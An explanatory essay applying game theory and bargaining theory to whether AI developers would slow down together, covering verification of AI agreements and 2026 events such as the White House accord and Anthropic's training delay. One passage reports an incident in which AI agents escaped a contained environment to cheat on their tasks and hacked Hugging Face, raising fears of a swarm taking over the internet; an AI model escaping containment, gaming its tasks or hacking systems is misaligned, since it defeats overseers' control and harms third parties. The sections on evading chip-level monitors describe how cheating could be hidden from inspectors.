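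A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even with the 90% maximum, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race carried only a 10% risk and was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe.

The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People played Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that when two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, and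 those who were behind more often.

The response to an opponent's last move is fairly clear in the data. The effect of being ahead is much weaker, and was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. Because the researchers found both patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, another experiment should test them. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment offers some evidence about rivalry but none about free-riding on a shared danger.

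*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models in place of people and extends it to more than two companies. The models tended towards extreme strategies and varied less than people did, so simulations with language models may be a poor guide to what human executives would do.

### Can talk of a race create one?

In the assurance game at $p = 0.5$, Alder proceeds carefully if it thinks Birch is 70% likely to be careful, but races if it thinks the figure is 60%. A few speeches about an unstoppable race could lower its estimate by that much. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier warnings that the language of a race can undermine cooperation on responsible development.

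Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an example from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. American intelligence already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its own programme instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. False beliefs helped start the build-up but cannot explain all of it, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, after learning the truth.

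Rival AI developers also read each other's announcements. Shortly after the Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. The announcement is evidence that Alibaba intends to race, but it is weaker evidence about what China would do if the United States offered to stop.

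*Against racing to AGI* goes further and argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation offers most of the same benefits with much less risk. In both tables, Alder and Birch are better off if both are careful than if both go fast. But when $p$ is 0.2, each would do even better by going fast while the other is careful, and each would go fast even without any talk of a race.

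## Would anyone keep an agreement about AI?

Suppose Alder and Birch sign an agreement to go carefully. In the prisoner's dilemma they faced at $p = 0.2$, each gets 0.6 if both keep their word and 0.48 if both race, so both want to sign. But each would get 0.8 by racing while the other stays careful. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that all parties prefer fails because at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

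### Repeating the game

The promise becomes more credible if the companies will deal with each other again. Suppose they play the game once for each new generation of models, and each threatens to race forever if the other ever races. Let $T$ be the payoff for racing against a careful rival (the temptation), $R$ the payoff when both are careful (the reward) and $P$ the payoff when both race (the punishment). The *discount factor* $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now.

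A company that keeps the agreement gets $R$ in every round, worth $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. A company that cheats gets $T$ once and $P$ ever after, worth $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With $T = 0.8$, $R = 0.6$ and $P = 0.48$, the threshold is 0.2/0.32 = 0.625. A company keeps the agreement if it values the next round at 95% of this one, but cheats if that figure is 50%.

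The threat is believable because once Alder expects Birch to go fast, Alder's best reply is to go fast too. But the condition only makes cooperation possible, and the companies will still race if both expect a race from the start.

### When somebody can win for good

A company can retaliate against cheating only if there is a next round. Suppose that after each round there is a chance $q$ that one company pulls so far ahead that its rival can never affect it again, and that cheating doesn't change this chance. Retaliation is then possible only with probability $1-q$, so cooperation requires $\delta(1-q) \geq 0.625$. With a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.95, cooperation fails once $q$ exceeds about 34%. This formalizes the worry that a decisive lead in AI would remove the threat of retaliation that makes promises credible.

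The problem is worse if cheating itself can bring the decisive lead. Suppose neither company can win for good while both are careful, but a company that cheats has a chance $k$ of winning for good, which is worth 1 in every later round. If the attempt fails, its rival retaliates as before. With a discount factor of 0.95, a company has an incentive to cheat once $k$ is above 21%. More patience raises this threshold only slightly, to 23% for a company that cares about the distant future as much as the present.

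The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Repeated interaction can't keep the peace between them, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate later.

A permanent disaster has the opposite effect. In the calculations above, both companies lose only one round's payoff in a disaster. If a disaster ended the game for both of them, a cheater would risk its own future payoffs, and the original threshold would fall from 0.625 to about 0.43.

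### Why rational parties fight

Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war, given that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The first state then expects 0.5 from war and the second expects 0.3, so both would prefer to war any split that gives the first between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon identified three reasons why they might still fail to reach such a deal.

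One is private information that a side has a motive to misrepresent. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about its own army, but it couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to fight. An AI developer with a secret breakthrough could be in the same position.

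Another explanation is that the stakes may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can sit on. Fearon found this less convincing, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that it isn't a separate explanation. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds each would have in a war, and save the cost of fighting. They don't because the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

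That leaves commitment problems, which can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. Powell pointed out that learning more about a rival can make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and grew willing to fight as it became more certain.

### A promise from the side that is growing stronger

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, jointly control an AI that will earn 1 a year for ten years. Either can start a fight for sole control, in the courts or by sabotage. A fight settles who controls the AI for good but destroys 20% of all earnings from then on. This year each has an even chance of winning. Next year Alder will open a data centre that permanently raises its chance to 90%.

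Splitting the earnings equally would give each company 5. A fight this year would give each 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 on average, so both prefer the split. But next year, with nine years of earnings left, Alder could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 9 = 6.48 from a fight. It would no longer settle for 4.5, and Birch could keep at most 9 − 6.48 = 2.52. Even if Alder hands over everything the AI earns this year, Birch gets at most 3.52 in total, which is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now. Birch therefore fights now, and each company expects 4 instead of the 5 it would have got from the split.

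Alder would promise to honour the equal split, and might mean it. But Birch knows that in a year Alder will have a strong reason to break the promise. Fearon stressed that the declining side in such a case fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not a later attack by its rival.

Powell gave a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let $M_1(t)$ be what the rising party can secure by fighting at time $t$, $M_2(t)$ what the other party can secure, and $B$ the total they can divide if nobody fights. Bargaining fails when

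$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)].$$

The left side is how much the rising party's power grows by the next period, and the right side is what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, ignoring discounting, the left side is 6.48 − 4 = 2.48 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If Alder's chance of winning rose by ten percentage points a year for four years, the companies could adjust the split each year and never fight. Alder could also limit its growth. The companies would stay at peace if its chance rose to no more than 83%, so Alder would do better to put some of its new chips under Birch's control than to keep them all. Fearon found a precedent in the older European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With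 China*, similarly argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place.

Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Handing over chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could shift the balance in the same way. A shared AI that gives more influence to whoever predicts better has a related problem, because a party that is losing influence may want to leave while it still has some.

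The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasons for war to AI. It argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and that commitment problems are the more important reason. The theory explains how such a war could start, but not how likely it is. Fearon doubted that fear of a rising Russia alone was enough to cause the First World War, though he thought it made Germany more willing to risk war.

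Commitment problems can also arise between AI agents that act for people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists commitment and trust among seven risk factors for systems of many agents. Software may eventually let agents bind themselves more firmly than people can, but Hammond and colleagues warn that this would also make it easier to commit to threats or mistakes.

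### What inspectors would have to see

Some parties would keep an agreement if they could see their rivals keeping it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm two things: that operators are using their declared computing power as they claim, and that nobody is using undeclared computing power, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

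Large training runs are the easiest to find because they need so many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power). This figure rests on one study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller centres are harder to identify because their cooling equipment is much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. The paper also estimates that even a thorough search of ownership records would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips unaccounted for.

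These limits matter because some proposals cover much smaller clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. One reason for such a low threshold is distributed training, in which developers link small clusters to carry out one large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in this technique could make it unsafe to exempt small clusters from monitoring.

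Research is harder to observe than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that around half of the new algorithms used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The paper lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and sting operations. Many of these would work better while people still do most of the research than after AI systems take it over.

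A company could also use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters too. The company also couldn't prove that it had deleted the model, because even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and are easy to copy. An agreement not to train such a model is therefore much easier to verify than an agreement not to use it.

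Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 somewhere between seven months and just over two years from now.

### Missed cheating and false alarms

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose the companies play the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.95 and retaliate only when inspectors catch a cheat. If nobody can win for good, a 9% chance of catching a cheat in each round is enough to deter both companies from cheating. If there is a 20% chance in each round that somebody wins for good, the inspectors need a 53% chance of catching a cheat. If the chance that somebody wins for good is 34%, even certain detection is barely enough.

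False alarms make the agreement less valuable and cheating more tempting. Suppose an honest company has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm in each round, and any alarm ends the agreement. The agreement then lasts 20 rounds on average and loses about half of its advantage over racing. Because honest companies have less to lose, the inspectors need to catch cheats 22% of the time instead of 9%. The companies could investigate alarms before they retaliate, but that would give a real cheat more time.

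### Why inspection can reveal secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the two sides never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

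Access that lets a rival check that you are complying can also let it find your weaknesses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley draws on, think this is a main reason why arms control is so rare. For Alder and Birch, mutual caution is worth only 0.12 more per round than racing. If inspections leak secrets worth more than that, the agreement isn't worth having even if nobody cheats.

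Baker and colleagues propose that devices vetted by both sides analyse the data and reveal as little as possible beyond whether the operator complied. Daley warns that better tools for spotting violations can also extract more secrets from the same records.

### The state of verification research

Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These human methods could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. In 2025, many of the technical methods had not yet been built or rigorously tested, and Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around them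 until research had advanced much further.

Researchers have since begun to run such tests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded its electric current for 23.4 hours. The operator declares what work the chip will do, such as answering users' questions, and inspectors record the current as it does so. Software then flags any current that looks different from that recording. Although the software was given no examples of forbidden training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

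This clearly improves on earlier detectors, which learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that those detectors were 97% or 98% accurate, but that one of them caught only 43% of training when it was disguised in a way the detector had not learned from.

The new method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is good for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator could also secretly run some training while inspectors make the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 in those recordings, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still flagged undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it only with that would have thought it was working. The experiment used a small model, and Kimpson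 did not test an operator who adapts its disguises to the detector.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, rather than monitoring every chip. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) is a joint survey of the options by Chinese and Western researchers. It judges that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

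### Reasons to expect that agreements could hold

The pessimistic calculations depend on the length of a round, which is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Suppose a round lasts a year, the discount factor is 0.95 and there is a 40% chance each year that somebody wins for good. Cooperation fails, because 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 is below the 0.625 needed. If the companies can detect cheating and respond within a month, the same yearly figures give a combined monthly factor of about 0.95, and cooperation holds easily. Quick detection can therefore sustain cooperation even when the competition is likely to end soon, as long as a month of cheating isn't enough to win outright.

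Companies in the same country can also ask their government to enforce the deal. A fine of more than 0.2 for going fast would turn Alder and Birch's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a fine of more than 0.32 would make caution the best choice whatever the other company did. If the government catches only half of all violations, the fines need to be twice as large.

States have no government above them, but they can punish each other. Salib argues that the United States must be prepared to use threats to get China to accept a mutual slowdown. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and proposes making cheating detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that each side does better by complying. Much of the technical work does not cover the consequences of cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten,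 for instance, do not specify what should happen after inspectors find a violation.

Rivals can also start with a partial agreement. The 1963 treaty banned all but the tests that were hardest to verify. Wagman suggests that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, that would trigger a slowdown. Daley considers a weaker deal, in which each country declares its large training runs but doesn't have to limit them, which would still reduce the risk of surprise. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends building on a narrower agreement from November 2024 about AI in nuclear command and control. That agreement is easier to keep because neither country has much to gain by letting a machine decide to launch nuclear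 weapons.

Arms control shows that rivals can make agreements without trusting each other. Scher notes that nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means, and banned interference with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, with no right of refusal, although no member has ever done so. AI also has a physical bottleneck, since only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track all new chips today, or halt production if they had to.

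The nuclear precedent is weaker in one respect. Some Cold War agreements relied on both sides remaining vulnerable to each other, so neither could expect to win for good by cheating. Daley notes that a race for AI might produce a lasting monopoly, and a country that expected to gain that monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring. He thinks an agreement is most plausible while neither side can be sure its lead would last.

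## What happened when AI developers tried to slow down together?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading lab agreed to pause, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

Few of the signatories ran a frontier lab, so developers learned little from the letter about what their rivals would do. By 2026, several people leading the race to develop AI were asking for a slowdown.

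### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools a slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

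The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

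This matters in an assurance game, where Alder goes carefully only if it is confident enough that Birch will too. Worries at Birch might raise Alder's confidence, but only if they are public. Still, signing did not commit any company to anything. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how dangerous ones might behave. One reason he now supported a slowdown was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. He believed this had sped up progress drastically since about the summer.

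The other was an incident in which OpenAI lost control of a swarm of AI agents. The agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. In the game between Alder and Birch, this kind of evidence could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, provided both companies believe it.

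His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

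Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals did, but it made no such commitment to slow down. Starting with evaluators makes sense if companies mainly need to see what their rivals are doing. But it would also suit a company that wanted to look cautious and keep racing, because admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind.

Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Their agreement is weak evidence about what the companies would do. In either game, Alder and Birch both prefer mutual caution to a race, so both would sincerely call for a joint slowdown. The endorsements are evidence only against the idea that the companies would rather all race than all be careful.

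A promise to be careful may not reveal much either. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in an assurance game can have a reason to promise cooperation without intending to cooperate. Suppose Alder secretly plans to go fast when the risk is 50%. Its expected payoff is 0.5 if Birch is careful and 0.3 if Birch goes fast too. Alder wants Birch to be careful even if it plans to go fast itself, so it would make the same promise either way. Birch would learn more from an action that a company planning to race would lose too much by taking.

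### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published an agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies promised to adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to progress reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. The accord names no penalty for breaking these promises, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding",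 and the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a description of it as "almost like a constitution".

None of the promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day the companies made the promises, Trump backed a rapid build-out of data centres, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

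Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. If he is right, developers face no dilemma and have no reason to slow down. But Nvidia sells chips to the competing developers and earns more when they all speed up, so its signature is weak evidence that a developer would accept a slower pace.

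In early December the six companies added deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that each had agreed to do three things by 31 December: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of its independent board committee.

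The pledges are still voluntary, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. But a promise with a date is easier to check, and in January a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is. That would show whether the companies keep easy promises, though it would be a poor guide to whether they would keep harder ones.

### The second essay

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful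 AI first.

The speed limit Amodei suggested putting into law would be a waiting period. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it is still dissatisfied in January. It had also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

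In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time this would gain. The table gives his median estimates, all highly uncertain, for two milestones. For waiting periods, he assumes that developers apply them throughout the time when AI is speeding up its own development.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
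|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Using a model, Lifland found that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both could be right, since six weeks may be a long time for a company to go without its next product even if the delay barely changes when the most dangerous systems arrive.

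Olle Häggström was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After the second essay, he decided that 85 km/h would have been fairer than 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement took off. With a 14-day wait for each, the total would be 84 days. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

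### Has anyone slowed down?

Anthropic has made the most specific claims. The release pause is the easiest for outsiders to check, since customers can see which models are on sale. But they can't see which models a company uses internally, and those models help build the next generation.

The delay to pretraining is harder to confirm. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model. That is part of the normal cycle and would look the same as a pause from outside. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. A third argued that Anthropic would not sacrifice people's trust for such a small gain unless superintelligence was only months away. This is the reasoning of a repeated game, and it fails when one company thinks it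 is about to win for good.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is in a better position to find out whether Anthropic delayed a large training run. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators with an employee's access could check whether such a run had begun in November. For now, the public has only Anthropic's word for the delay, and outsiders have not publicly confirmed that any developer has slowed down.

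METR's published work points towards faster progress. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help. METR was estimating how much AI contributes, not comparing the months before and after September, so the finding can't show whether Amodei's first essay changed anything. To return to the pace of unaided research, Anthropic would have to give up almost half its current speed, and neither a six-week delay nor a 14-day wait comes close to that.

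The stock market gives mixed evidence about how much a company would lose by slowing. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay his company's listing. Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most in history, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On the morning it announced the six-week training delay, its shares were up about 8% at $98.85, above the $83 offer price. Shares move for many reasons, but investors did not obviously punish the announcement. They may have judged that Anthropic could delay for six weeks without losing its place in the race, in which case we can infer little about how they would react to a long slowdown.

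### Antitrust law and the charge of self-interest

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The obvious difficulty is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A private deal between Anthropic and OpenAI to develop models more slowly could look very much like such an agreement. The companies that most need a binding agreement may therefore be unable to sign one unless a government imposes it or exempts them.

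Such deals are legally suspect because companies that agree to compete less can profit at their customers' expense, and they could use safety as an excuse. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative commentary, asks who stands to gain most from the rules Amodei proposes. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

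Some of his proposals would favour large companies. If testing, audits and embedded evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be less than 0.1% of what Anthropic raised in November, but it could keep a small rival out of the market.

Other parts of Amodei's plan fit the charge less well. The waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders and give those behind a chance to catch up. He also opposes a federal law that would broadly stop states from passing stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulation. A company looking for protection would normally want the opposite on both points. His motives may still be mixed, but a rule that helps an incumbent can also reduce risk.

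By early December, no bill that would set the pace of frontier AI had become law, so the companies had no legislation to coordinate around. Trump opposed federal legislation when he announced the accord, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called consensus "elusive". Amodei also supports three bills aimed at restraining China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, backs them too in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). These bills would do more to protect the American lead than to slow American companies.

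A deal among the accord's six signatories would also leave out other developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines, although Thinking Machines' chief scientist had signed the employees' statement. Every company outside a slowdown gains ground on those inside it, which makes joining less attractive. A law would solve this problem within the United States, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

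### China

In September the risk of AI catastrophe topped the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump hosted a state visit that month, and the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his second essay.

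A hotline does not limit what either country builds, but it may help each side learn about accidents it would otherwise have to guess at. Shared evidence of danger can help make caution worthwhile for both. In one hopeful precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial ban on nuclear tests. The hotline did not bring about the treaty, though, and they had already been negotiating about tests for years.

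China may find the terms Amodei has in mind hard to accept. He promised in September that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates. If Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein are right that China will not accept permanent second place, it will refuse an offer to slow down together that preserves the existing gap.

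The American threat of "throttling" that they recommend could work by leaving China worse off without a deal, just as Alder's threatened lawsuit improved its bargaining position against Birch. But the threat could also backfire if China concludes that the United States will try to hold it back even if it signs a deal, and that its best protection is to build more of its own chips and race harder.

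The United States could slow down without China for a while because it is ahead, though Amodei says its lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland objects that this is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an intense effort to negotiate an international slowdown. Developers would start again only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how much cooperation is necessary than about whether it is possible. A handful of American companies can delay AI for long enough if making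 it safe takes a year, but not if it takes ten, however well they cooperate. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a campaign called Team Human, which also demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Connor Martin, the security expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". He says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But this reluctance fits an assurance game at least as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder goes fast even when it is certain Birch will be careful, so assurance doesn't help.

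A company might refuse to go first in either game. Its behavior would differ between the two only once it was confident that its rivals were being careful, and no AI developer has been in that position yet.

On the pessimistic reading, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and have made only pledges that required them to give up little. They endorsed a slowdown that nobody had the power to impose, signed an accord without penalties, and supported more data centres. Anthropic set its own waiting period at only 14 days.

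On the optimistic reading, the developers are in an assurance game and have been building confidence one step at a time. Employees published their fears in July, their leaders agreed in September, and one company then let evaluators in and gave up six weeks without asking for anything in return. Amodei says the 14 days may grow. We would also expect a short wait from a company that is willing to be careful but still doubts that the others will be.

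Anthropic's delay fits the optimistic reading slightly better, if it was real and the company lost something by it. A firm in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not slow down alone. But Anthropic may get something in exchange. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract talented staff and rivals copy the practices to compete for them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Recruits who prefer a careful company change the payoffs in the same way as customers who pay extra for one. Competition for staff might be enough to make rivals adopt embedded evaluators, but it is much less likely to make them give up months of progress. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that this pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading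 company and that leading speeds up the whole field.

A conditional offer would be a better test than another statement. Suppose Anthropic promised to raise its waiting period from 14 days to 60 once evaluators confirmed that OpenAI and Google had done the same. If the companies are in an assurance game, they should accept and keep waiting as long as they can see the others waiting, even without penalties for stopping. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they might also accept, but they would use their new models early as soon as they expected to go unpunished, so the deal would need penalties to hold.

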